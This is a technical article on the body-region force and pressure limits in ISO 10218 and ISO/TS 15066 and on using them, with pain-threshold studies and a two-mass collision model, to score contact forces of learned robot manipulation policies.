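# Using the contact force limits of collaborative robot standards to score learned robot policies

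## Robots that may touch people, and policies that learn to move them

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves parts or tools in a factory. Robot applications have traditionally kept operators out of the work area while the robot is active, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices collaborative robots*. But some work needs a robot and a person in the same place, because robots offer precision and endurance while people are better at tasks that nobody can specify exactly. In a *collaborative application*, a person and a powered industrial robot share a space for at least part of the task.

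*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the main safety standard, ISO 10218. The 2011 edition defined a "collaborative robot" as a type of machine. The 2025 edition drops that term and uses "collaborative" to describe an application, which includes the workpiece, the task program and the supporting equipment as well as the arm. The change is sensible, since even a light arm with rounded edges is dangerous when it holds a knife. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) treats the belief that such arms are safe by design as itself a risk, because people who hold it install too few controls.

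The 2011 edition listed four ways to let people into a robot's workspace. In a *safety-rated monitored stop*, the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and stays halted until the person leaves. In *hand guiding*, the arm moves only as the operator steers it by hand. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the robot slows or stops early enough that it never reaches the person while moving. In *power and force limiting*, the robot may keep moving close to a person, and may bump or press against them, as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits.

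Power and force limiting is the only collaborative mode that allows for a moving robot to hit someone. Two of the other modes prevent collisions by stopping the arm or keeping it at a distance, and in hand guiding the operator touches the robot to command it. Zanella and colleagues identify power and force limiting as the only mode that accounts for physical interaction between robot and human. It is also the only one that requires a limit on how hard a collision may be. That limit depends on whether the body part is clamped (*quasi-static contact*) or takes a short push and can recoil (*transient contact*).

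The list is shorter in the 2025 edition. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, counts three types of collaboration: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Hartmann and colleagues report that "monitored standstill" is now one of the general safety functions. Umbreit says power and force limiting has become much more important in practice in recent years, and that robots in this mode usually have no fence.

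### The documents that hold the limits

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1, first published in 2006, is for robot manufacturers. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that turn an arm into a working installation, and was first published in 2011 together with a revised Part 1. That edition named the four modes, including one that lets a moving arm touch people, in a brief clause that gave no details of how to implement them.

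ISO/TS 15066 filled the gap in 2016. It is a 33-page technical specification, a less formal document than a full international standard. Its Annex A lists the maximum force and pressure that a robot may exert on each of 29 regions of the human body. For nearly a decade, integrators had to use the standard and the specification together.

The revision of ISO 10218 took almost eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO (2025) published the new Part 2 in February of that year. It has 223 pages and incorporates most of the specification, with the body-region limits in Annex M and the method for measuring contact force and pressure in Annex N. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits were carried over unchanged, and they treat the two documents as interchangeable for these limits.

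Both annexes are "informative", which in ISO's vocabulary means that they offer guidance and impose no requirement. By contrast, the committee made Annex L, which contains the separation distance formula for speed and separation monitoring, "normative", or binding. Yet the binding clause on power and force limiting refers the reader to Annex M, and another clause requires the integrator to measure forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Annex M is an essential reference whatever its formal status. An integrator could in principle justify other numbers, but in practice everyone uses these.

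The old specification's catalogue entry, ISO (2016), still lists it as current after a review in 2022, and as due for revision. Robotics researchers mostly still cite "ISO/TS 15066" when they mean the limits, and Zanella and colleagues do so deliberately because the name is more familiar. Since 7 September 2026, both parts of the new edition of ISO 10218 have been harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to conform to the safety requirements they cover.

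### Policies that learn from demonstrations

In a conventional installation, an engineer writes the task program and the arm repeats it. A *learned policy* replaces that program with a controller trained from data to map observations to robot actions. The arm's path then depends on the camera images at that moment, and nobody specifies it in advance.

The kind of learned policy that now attracts most attention is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Its developers start from a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on images and text from the web, and fine-tune it to output robot motion. The term dates from RT-2, a Google model of 2023 whose designers wrote robot actions as text tokens so that a language model could produce them. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, treat such a policy as a probability distribution over actions, given three kinds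 of input:

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") and $q_t$ for the robot's state, such as its joint and gripper positions. The output $A_t$ is a chunk of the next $H$ actions. Chunks are useful partly because a model with several billion parameters may run only a few times a second, while an arm needs commands tens of times a second. The arm may therefore act on an out-of-date image for a fraction of a second.

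Most of the training is imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions, and the training procedure adjusts the policy until its actions match the person's. Researchers then test the policy in *rollouts*, each of which is one run on one task from one starting state. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts that reach the goal before time runs out. Testing on real hardware is slow. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, gave each policy 40 rollouts per task, each limited to 60 seconds, and needed almost 2,500 rollouts for the full comparison. Simulation is cheaper and easier to repeat, and two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa, are now standard for comparing policies.

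*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 manipulation tasks, originally built to study how a robot retains old skills while it learns new ones. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one factor (the spatial layout, the objects or the goal), and a fourth suite of 100 tasks mixes all three. Every task has an instruction, a starting arrangement and a goal made of logical predicates such as On(A, B) or Open(X). The simulation ends when all the predicates are true. Formally, the goal is a function $g: \mathcal{S} \to \{0,1\}$ that maps the state of the scene to either failure (0) or success (1).

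Policies now score close to the maximum on this test. Kadam and Parsa describe a fine-tuning recipe that raised the average LIBERO score of the open model OpenVLA from 76.5% to 97.1%. They also review evidence that some policies with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

The original *RoboCasa* (2024) had 100 tasks and 120 kitchen scenes. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany et al., 2026) expanded it to 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens, in which an arm on a wheeled base opens drawers, turns taps or packs a lunch. The protocol gives a policy 30 trials per task, marks each as a success or a failure, and averages the results. In the paper's first comparison, the best of four policies completed 43.0% of trials on the 18 single-skill tasks and 20.0% on average over all the tasks tested. A newer policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1,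 has since reached 81.9% on the same single-skill tasks.

### Where force drops out

The benchmarks record the same success whether a bowl is set down softly or slammed onto the plate, because both outcomes satisfy On(bowl, plate). Contact force is also absent from the policies themselves. In the RoboCasa365 experiments, the policies receive three camera images, the instruction, and the position of the base, the hand and the gripper, but no force reading. They output motion, and the force that a motion produces depends on what is in the way. A command to lower the gripper by two centimetres is harmless in free air but may be violent above a countertop. The training procedure penalises departures from the demonstrated action and does not take into account how hard anything was hit.

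Better cameras would not fully solve this. *PSR* (2026), a paper on manipulation with heavy contact, points out that states that look alike can involve different contact forces. *A2I-VLA* (2026) likewise describes force and touch as information that vision alone cannot reliably supply. The hand and the object also tend to hide the point of contact when seeing it matters most.

A learned policy need not be rough. Human demonstrators slow down as they approach a surface (in the recordings of Parés-Morlans and colleagues, their movements shrink almost to nothing during contact), and a policy that copies their motion may also copy some of their gentleness. But it has no explicit representation of force that would let it detect when the copied motion has gone wrong.

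Developers can add a force sensor, but a sensor alone does not seem to be enough. Parés-Morlans and colleagues fitted one to the wrist of a real arm and tested several versions of one VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, on five tasks that included inserting a plug and switching a button from pushed to locked. The plain version succeeded in 39% of rollouts. Two earlier designs that feed force readings into the model, rebuilt on the same base, succeeded in 40.5% and 37.5%, no real improvement. The researchers' own version reached 66%, though a change to the training schedule that has nothing to do with force accounted for 17 of the 27 points gained. Force helped most clearly in inserting a key into a lock that the cameras could not see into. Policies that failed at this task did not detect that the key had hit its stop, and they kept pushing. Success rose from 15% to 37.5% with the new training schedule and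 to 60% once force was added. Even here, the policy used force readings to finish the task, and the researchers still scored it by how often it succeeded.

### Judging a policy by its contacts

If a policy's success score doesn't measure contact force, force should be scored separately, which requires a limit on acceptable contact. Researchers who set that limit after seeing how the tested policies behave can choose one that makes the policies look good or bad. The collaborative robot standards already provide limits in newtons, which were set by others for reasons unrelated to any policy. We therefore propose recording the contacts in each rollout and judging the policy by whether any of them exceeds the standard's limits.

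*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this approach. It ran 24 existing VLAs on LIBERO and RoboCasa365 tasks, without retraining them or adding new scenarios, and checked the simulator logs against a set of safety rules. One rule caps contact force at 200 N, which the paper describes as a simulator proxy for ISO/TS 15066. Fifteen policies with LIBERO success rates above 90% still broke at least one rule in 18–28% of their rollouts. The rules also cover tilted cups, slipping grasps and objects knocked out of place, so this range is not a rate of excessive force.

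The scenes contain no people, and Fan and colleagues say that their thresholds do not certify anything. Whether a force score is still evidence about danger to people depends on three questions. The first is what the limit means, since the standard sets it for a region of the human body and a type of contact, and it does not directly apply to a cupboard door. The second is whether the force is measured correctly. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief peaks and that the magnitudes depend partly on the software. The third and hardest is whether the result tells us about harm. A policy that rams a pan into a shelf at 250 N in an empty kitchen might do the same to a hand on that shelf, or it might stop well short of any hand it could see, and its score would be the same in either case.

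## What the body-region limits measure

Each of the 29 body regions in the standard's list is a single point, such as the middle of the forehead, the pad of the forefinger or the shin, with its own pressure limit. The points fall into 12 larger regions, and all the points in a region share one force limit. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report on pain measurements at the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF, reproduces the pressure limits. The table combines the two for eight regions and gives a range where the points in a region have different pressure limits.

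| Body region | Force limit, pressing (N) | Pressure limit, pressing (N/cm²) | Force limit, brief knock (N) | Pressure limit, brief knock (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none | none |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none | none |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 | 240–340 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 | 280 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 420 | 320–420 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 320 | 360–380 |
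| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 | 380–600 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 210–220 | 260 | 420–440 |

The other four force limits for pressing are 150 N for the neck, 150 N for the upper arm, 180 N for the pelvis and 220 N for the thigh and knee.

"Pressing" here is the standard's quasi-static contact, and a "brief knock" is its transient contact. Both limits double for transient contact, which lasts less than 0.5 seconds. Zanella and colleagues explain that the standard needs a multiplier because the studies behind the limits covered only slow, sustained loads, and tissue tolerates short loads better.

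The doubling does not apply to the head. The standard's table lists the multiplier for the skull, forehead and face as "not applicable", so a robot is allowed no extra force when it hits a face quickly. The standard also requires designers to prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable. The 65 N limit for the face is therefore a maximum for accidental contact, not a force the robot may apply in normal operation.

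A force limit is easy to apply to the wrong body region. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a paper on touch-sensitive robot covers, takes 280 N as the standard's limit for a knock. That is the doubled limit for a hand or a chest, but the paper's calculation uses the mass of a human arm, and the doubled limit for an arm is 300 or 320 N.

A single collision may include both kinds of contact. Zanella and colleagues describe a short impact followed by a phase in which the robot pushes or crushes the body part. A gripper that hits a forearm with 250 N and then presses on it with 180 N stays under the 320 N limit for impact but exceeds the 160 N limit for pressing.

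### A pain experiment and a literature search

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes. (DGUV is the German Social Accident Insurance, which paid for much of the research in this field.) The researchers held about 100 healthy adults still with vacuum mattresses and pressed a small plunger, with a 14 mm by 14 mm square face and well-rounded edges, against each of the 29 points. The force rose by only 2 to 5 N per second, and the volunteers pressed a button when the pressure first became painful. The researchers measured each point three times and got about 9,000 usable readings of total force and of the pressure across the plunger's face.

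According to Behrens and Pliske, the standard's limit for each point is the third quartile of these pain thresholds, so about three out of four volunteers had already felt pain by the time the load reached the limit. The limits are therefore not conservative for pain, although Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots called them conservative in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). They may be conservative relative to the loads that cause injury.

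The force limits are older and have a different origin. DGUV's *Occupational safety at workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010) describes how its research institute, the IFA, searched for documented injuries and medical studies and analysed the mechanical loads that had caused the harm. The IFA checked the quality of these data against preliminary measurements, then worked with an expert committee of the insurers to derive limits for each body region.

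Accounts differ on whether the Mainz study later replaced these older forces. DGUV's page on the experiment credits it with both the force and pressure limits. But DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) mentions only pressure values among the results that went into the standards, and Fraunhofer IFF (2019) classes the force values and the factor of two as unverified figures from the literature. The second account fits the numbers better. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) says the Mainz team reported a force threshold of 36 N for the abdomen, while the standard's limit is 110 N, about three times as high.

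*Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, a review funded by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, examined the force limits while the specification was still a draft. It assessed the evidence for the limits, the methods of testing a robot against them, and whether the whole approach was likely to protect people adequately. It also covered operators' behaviour and equipment failure rates, which matter because a fault can make a robot exceed the limits.

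### Testing the limits with a pendulum

The limits for knocks are open to the objection that nobody had measured them. The Mainz plunger took many seconds to reach the pain threshold, whereas a collision with a robot may peak within a few hundredths of a second. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a later study by Behrens and colleagues (2022) that did measure impacts, with 112 participants and 28 body locations.

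They tested slow clamping with a device like the one in Mainz, and impacts with a pendulum that weighed either 6.5 or 16.5 kg, roughly the mass that a collaborative robot presents in a collision. The experimenter started with gentle impacts and raised the speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop", up to a maximum of 1.25 m/s. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before impact. For blunt contact the pendulum carried a foam disc 30 mm across, and for harder, "semi-sharp" contact it carried the 14 mm aluminium square from the Mainz study. The doctors on the team ruled out testing the muscle at the side of the neck as too dangerous, so the study has 28 locations instead of 29.

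The next table compares the standard's force limits with those that Behrens and colleagues propose. They also use the third quartile of the pain thresholds, for a workforce that is 70% male.

| Body region | Pressing: standard (N) | Pressing: volunteers (N) | Knock: standard (N) | Knock: volunteers (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 60–110 | none | 90–150 |
| Face | 65 | 40 | none | 70 |
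| Chest | 140 | 60–80 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 60–110 | 420 | 100–180 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 80–100 | 320 | 140–180 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 120–160 | 280 | 250–390 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 130–150 | 260 | 260 |

The old literature values for the hand and the lower leg agree well with the forces at which most volunteers felt pain. The values for the trunk are about twice as high as those forces, and the difference is larger for knocks.

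The factor of two is closer to the measurements than its origins would suggest. Averaged over all locations, the volunteers' force limits for impact were 1.8 times those for clamping, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. In Behrens and Pliske's earlier analysis of the same programme of experiments, the ratio was 1.8 to 2.8 on the hand and 1.1 to 1.4 on the forehead, temple and jaw muscle. The low ratios on the head support the standard's decision not to double the limits there. The ratios for the breastbone (1.2) and the abdomen (1.3) suggest that these regions should have had a multiplier smaller than two.

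These thresholds may be too low because the researchers strapped each body part into a rigid frame to keep the pendulum on target. An arm that can swing away might take a harder blow before it hurts. Behrens and colleagues reply that the pendulum was free to bounce back, which imitates a free impact with the roles of pendulum and body part reversed. They concede that an exact imitation would have required matching the pendulum's mass to each body part.

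The Mainz pressure values have a more serious problem. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure on a control group of 11 people. The pain thresholds in newtons were similar in the two laboratories, but the Mainz pressures were on average about 2.8 times as high. For the abdomen, the 90th-percentile pressure threshold was 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in the control group. Soft tissue spreads a load, so a pressure of 335 N/cm² across even half of the plunger's face would need a force of about 335 N, nearly ten times the force that the Mainz volunteers reported as painful. The pressure film may be the cause, because it did not cover the rounded corners of the plunger and both teams had to estimate the missing values.

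Eleven people is a small group, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, and their pressures were on average only about 20% above the control group's. The standard's pressure limits are therefore probably too high. Behrens and colleagues propose 50 N/cm² instead of the standard's 140 for the abdomen, and 60 N/cm² instead of 260 for the palm.

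### Discomfort, pain and injury

As a load on the body grows, it causes discomfort, then pain, then the most pain the person can bear, and at some point the tissue bruises or breaks. The Mainz researchers and Behrens and colleagues measured *pain onset*, the moment when pressure turns into slight pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also measured the most pain that people would bear, testing 29 body parts in 40 men. Average pain onset ranged from 24 to 107 N across the body, and maximum bearable pain from 90 to 430 N, about four times as much.

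DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes the onset of injury as swelling or a minor bruise. Researchers' estimates of how far this lies from the onset of pain have changed. An account of an early research project that DGUV completed in 2011 puts pain thresholds "close to the onset of injury". Behrens and colleagues put the onset of bruising or swelling at about three times the onset of pain, but they rely on very few experiments and know of only one pilot study that tested it on several people. None of their own volunteers suffered even a slight injury.

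Officially, the limits mark the onset of pain. Behrens and colleagues read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any injury, however slight, and any unintended contact that exceeds the pain threshold. But other specialists describe the force limits as injury thresholds, which is understandable because the IFA derived them from injury data.

The 2022 experiments make it possible to say what the force limits mark in practice. Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve to the pain thresholds at each location:

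$$q(F) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{\ln F - \beta_0 - \beta_1 x}{\alpha}\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the share of a group that has felt pain by the time the force reaches $F$, and $x$ is the share of men in the group. The constants $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$ depend on the location and type of contact. For blunt clamping on the breastbone they are 3.61, 0.64 and 0.30. With these values and a workforce that is 70% male, $q \approx 0.95$ at the standard's 140 N limit for the chest, so about 95% of workers would feel pain before a robot pressing on their breastbone reached the limit. For the same 140 N on the palm, the figure is about 70%.

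If bruising begins at about three times the force at which pain begins, most of the force limits are below the level that bruises. At the breastbone, for example, pain from clamping begins at 80 N, which would put bruising at around 240 N, well above the limit of 140 N. The shoulder is an exception. Volunteers there reported pain at 60 N, so bruising might begin at about 180 N, but the standard allows 210 N. A force limit is therefore best read as a level that most people would find painful but that would usually leave no mark, and a contact just above it may not cause injury.

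### The same force on a smaller area

Force alone does not determine how much a contact hurts, because a narrow edge concentrates it. Behrens and Pliske combine the two limits in one curve. The permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area $A$ until it reaches the force limit, and from there on it stays level:

$$F_{\text{allowed}}(A) = \min(p_{\max} A,\ F_{\max})$$

They explain the shape by how pain signals add up in the spinal cord. A few strong signals from a small spot can cross the pain threshold, which the pressure limit guards against. Many weak signals from a broad area can also cross it, which is why there is a force limit.

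Suppose a robot holds a steady 100 N against the back of a hand. If it presses with a flat plate, it stays below the 140 N force limit. If it presses with an edge whose contact area is 0.25 cm², the pressure is 400 N/cm², about twice the 190–200 N/cm² limit for that part of the hand and well above the limit for any other part. The pressure limit allows only about 50 N on such an edge. On the back of the hand, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit when the contact area is below about 0.7 cm², which is smaller than a fingernail. With the lower pressure limits that Behrens and colleagues propose, this threshold would be about 2.5 cm² on the palm, so the pressure limit would be the stricter one in many more cases.

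The other volunteer result that Pei cites, about 168 N for a wedge and 272 N for a cylinder, shows how much shape matters. It comes from *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), in which Han, Park and colleagues swung a 13 kg pendulum at 37 men aged 19 to 32, striking the thigh and the deltoid muscle of the upper arm. They used two aluminium impactors, a wedge whose edge had a 5 mm radius and a cylinder with a 40 mm radius, both chosen to resemble the outer surfaces of ordinary collaborative robots. On average, the force peaked 28 to 41 milliseconds after first contact.

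At the deltoid, the third quartile of the pain thresholds was 168 N for the wedge and 272 N for the cylinder. At the thigh, it was 255 N for the wedge and 311 N for the cylinder. All four values are below the standard's doubled force limits, which are 300 N for the upper arm and 440 N for the thigh. The volunteers' limbs were free to move, so the strapping in the earlier experiments cannot fully explain why volunteers' thresholds fall below the standard's. The wedge also reddened the skin in two cases, both on the thigh, although it was not sharp by the usual definition.

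Han and colleagues also tried to record pressure, using a film sensor fixed to the impactors. They discarded the data because the sensor did not cover the contact surface evenly and was probably too slow for such short impacts. Such difficulties are common, which makes it tempting to check force alone.

Zanella and colleagues treat the tabulated forces as pressure limits multiplied by a nominal contact area of at most 1 cm², and argue that an integrator who knows the real area is larger may raise the permitted force in proportion. This is hard to reconcile with the level part of the curve, or with the fact that the force limits came from a separate body of injury data. It would also allow a robot to press a padded plate of 10 cm² against someone's abdomen with 1,400 N, about the weight of two people. A larger area lowers the pressure, but a heavy load can still crush what lies underneath.

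### Three verdicts on 200 N

Whether a peak force of 200 N from a force sensor or a simulator meets the standard depends on the circumstances of the contact, even if the contact area is large enough to keep the pressure within its limit.

If the robot hit a hand that was free to move away, and the contact lasted less than half a second, the limit is 280 N and the contact passes. According to the curves Behrens and colleagues fitted, the same contact would hurt about 30% of workers if it landed on the palm and a little over half if it landed on the back of the hand.

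If the robot squeezed the hand for a full second, the limit would be 140 N and the contact force would exceed it by 60 N. Nearly 90% of workers would feel pain in the palm.

If the robot touched a face, the limit is 65 N, however short the contact was. The reading would then be three times the limit, and almost everyone would feel pain.

The newer measurements agree with the standard in all three cases, but they would not agree in every case. For example, a 200 N knock on the breastbone is well within the standard's 280 N limit, yet the curves predict that it would hurt about 95% of workers.

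A single cap, such as the 200 N in SafeVLA-Bench, fits these limits poorly. For sustained pressing, 200 N is above the standard's limit for ten of the twelve body regions, all except the back and the thigh, so the cap is too lenient for them. For a brief knock, the cap is stricter than the standard for every region except the head, which has no separate limit for brief contact. Without the duration and the body part, a reading of 200 N can't show whether a robot complied with the standard.

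### Who and what the measurements leave out

All of these experiments excluded vulnerable people. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. Behrens and colleagues accepted only working-age people with no medical conditions that might put them at risk or distort the results, and Han and colleagues tested only young men. The defence is that the standard covers industrial workplaces, not the general public, so working-age adults are the right people to measure.

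Pain thresholds differ a good deal between healthy workers, which weakens that defence. For clamping on the breastbone, the fitted curve gives a limit of about 50 N for an all-female workforce and nearly 100 N for an all-male one. The defence does not apply at all in a home or a hospital, where a learned policy may well operate.

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) tests robots that touch and wash a person's arms and abdomen. It takes the clamping limits of Behrens and colleagues (100 N for the forearm and upper arm, 60 N for the abdomen) and multiplies them by 0.35, which gives 35 N and 21 N. The abdomen limit is then less than a fifth of the standard's 110 N. Lower limits are surely right for frail people, but the factor of 0.35 was chosen rather than measured.

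A second gap involves sharp objects. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reviews injury experiments and reports that the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged object clamps a body part. When the body part was free to move, critical skin injuries appeared only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. The paper concludes that a robot that cannot distinguish clamping from free impact should always assume clamping.

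*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes impact tests on animal tissue used in place of the human hand. The average force that caused a visible injury was 105 N for one impactor shape, and 280 N and 325 N for the other two. The results varied widely (the 105 N average has a standard deviation of 97 N), and dead tissue is an imperfect model of a living hand. Even so, the 105 N average is less than half the 280 N that the standard allows for an impact on the hand.

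The standard does not permit sharp surfaces on a collaborative robot. Behrens and colleagues cite earlier work that classes contact areas of 0.5 cm² as sharp, which would rule out the 0.25 cm² edge in the example above before anyone measured a force. This restriction works well in a factory, where an integrator can round off the gripper and choose the workpiece, but it is less useful for a policy that picks up forks and knives in a kitchen. Neither limit is meant for a blade, so a low force reading from a knife does not show that the contact is safe.

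The limits are also provisional. In ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the committee wrote that it expected the values for power and force limiting to change in future editions. Behrens and Pliske "strongly recommend" replacing the Mainz pressures, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the old values. Work on a revision, a new ISO 15066-1 on "Biomechanical thresholds and data", began on 23 June 2025, according to *Collaborative safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

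Other committees have reached different limits for similar contacts. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft report on contact between people and moving machine parts, sorts contacts by type and frequency. Its maximum force is 44 N for one class of impact, 120 N for another, and 22 N for one class of sustained contact.

Researchers can still use a provisional limit to compare policies, since the same limit applies to all of them. But if the revision adopts something like the volunteers' values, the limit for a knock on the chest will fall from 280 N to about 110 N, and many contacts that now pass will fail. Researchers will then have to repeat their rollouts to rescore them, unless they recorded the peak force, duration and area of each contact and not just whether it passed.

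## From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit applies at the moment of contact, when it is too late to slow down. An integrator has to know beforehand how fast the arm may move, so the standard's annex on body-region limits also contains a simple collision model that converts a force limit into a speed limit. Someone scoring a policy can use the model in reverse to see what, besides speed, determines the force of a collision.

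### Two masses and a spring

The model represents the robot as a block of mass $m_R$ and the body part as a block of mass $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them for the skin and flesh. Each mass is an *effective mass*, the inertia of the arm or body part at the contact point along the direction of impact. The stiffness is the force needed to compress the tissue per unit of distance, for example 75 N per millimetre for a hand.

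Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation step by step. The robot approaches at speed $v$ while the body part is at rest (if the person is moving, $v$ is the relative speed). On contact the spring starts to compress, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. Compression is greatest at the instant when both move at the same speed, $v_*$. With no outside force acting, momentum stays the same:

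$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\, v_*$$

At that instant the two blocks together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

$$\Delta K = \tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H) v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is the *reduced mass*. It is smaller than either mass, and if one is much lighter than the other, $\mu$ is close to the lighter one.

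The missing energy is now in the spring. A spring compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with a force $F = kx$ and stores $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, which equals $F^2/2k$. Setting this equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$ and inserting the force limit $F_{\max}$ gives the speed limit:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Rearranging the formula gives the predicted peak force of a collision, $F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$. Doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the reduced mass raises it by only about 41%.

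This model is simple because it makes many assumptions. A later article, *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), lists them: the impact is head-on and at a single point, the tissue behaves as a perfect spring, and there is no friction, damping or change in contact area.

Researchers disagree about a further assumption in the specification, that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning the two bodies do not bounce apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) argue in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* that real collisions are partly elastic, so the resulting speed limit is too strict. Zanella and colleagues reply that the bounce makes no difference, because the force peaks at the greatest compression and any bounce comes afterwards. They are right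 for an ideal spring, since the derivation above uses nothing that happens after the peak, so if the speed limit is often too strict, there must be another cause.

### The formula applied to a hand, a chest and a face

The table is for a robot with an effective mass of 9 kg. It uses the force limits from the previous section and the standard's masses and stiffnesses for the human body, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce.

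| Contact | Body part's effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Force limit (N) | Reduced mass (kg) | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 | 75 | 280 | 0.56 | 1.36 |
| Chest, free to move | 40 | 25 | 280 | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| Face, free to move | 4.4 | 75 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Hand, trapped, short impact | unlimited | 75 | 280 | 9 | 0.34 |
| Hand, trapped, sustained force | unlimited | 75 | 140 | 9 | 0.17 |

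The hand and the chest have the same force limit for a knock, 280 N, but the chest is a third as stiff, so it can absorb three times as much energy before reaching that limit (about 1.6 joules, against 0.5 for the hand). The robot may still hit a free hand at twice the speed allowed for the chest, because the hand is light and is pushed away. At 1.36 m/s the arm carries 8.4 joules of kinetic energy, and only a sixteenth of that compresses the hand. The chest is backed by most of the body's mass, so it absorbs about four-fifths of the arm's energy.

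The standard's masses for body parts can differ from the parts' own weights. Zanella and colleagues note that an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but the standard assigns it 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away. Experimenters use these masses to build artificial body parts. For example, the pendulum tests in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* start from the standard's 0.6 kg for a hand, 2 kg for a lower arm and 3 kg for an upper arm.

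All of these speeds assume a contact area large enough for the force limit to apply. If the robot strikes the back of the hand with an edge of 0.25 cm², the pressure limit for a knock allows only about 100 N. The speed limit for the free hand then drops from 1.36 to about 0.5 m/s.

### When the hand cannot move away

The last two rows of the table describe a hand that lies on a bench or against a wall. It cannot recoil, so the model treats its mass as infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's effective mass, 9 kg instead of 0.56 kg, and the force at any speed is four times as high. An arm that hits a free hand at the permitted 1.36 m/s produces 280 N, but it would produce about 1,120 N if the hand were flat on a table.

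Being trapped matters much less for a chest. The reduced mass rises only from 7.3 to 9 kg, which lowers the speed limit for a short impact from 0.65 to 0.59 m/s.

Zanella and colleagues criticise the standard because it lowers the force limit for a clamped body part but leaves the mass in the formula unchanged. For a hand, a force limit of 140 N and a mass of 0.6 kg give a speed limit of 0.68 m/s. If the hand cannot move, contact at that speed produces 560 N, four times the force limit. In their later article, they call a finite body mass "physically inconsistent" for such contacts. The objection seems decisive, because a body part that cannot recoil does not behave like a 0.6 kg block on a frictionless surface.

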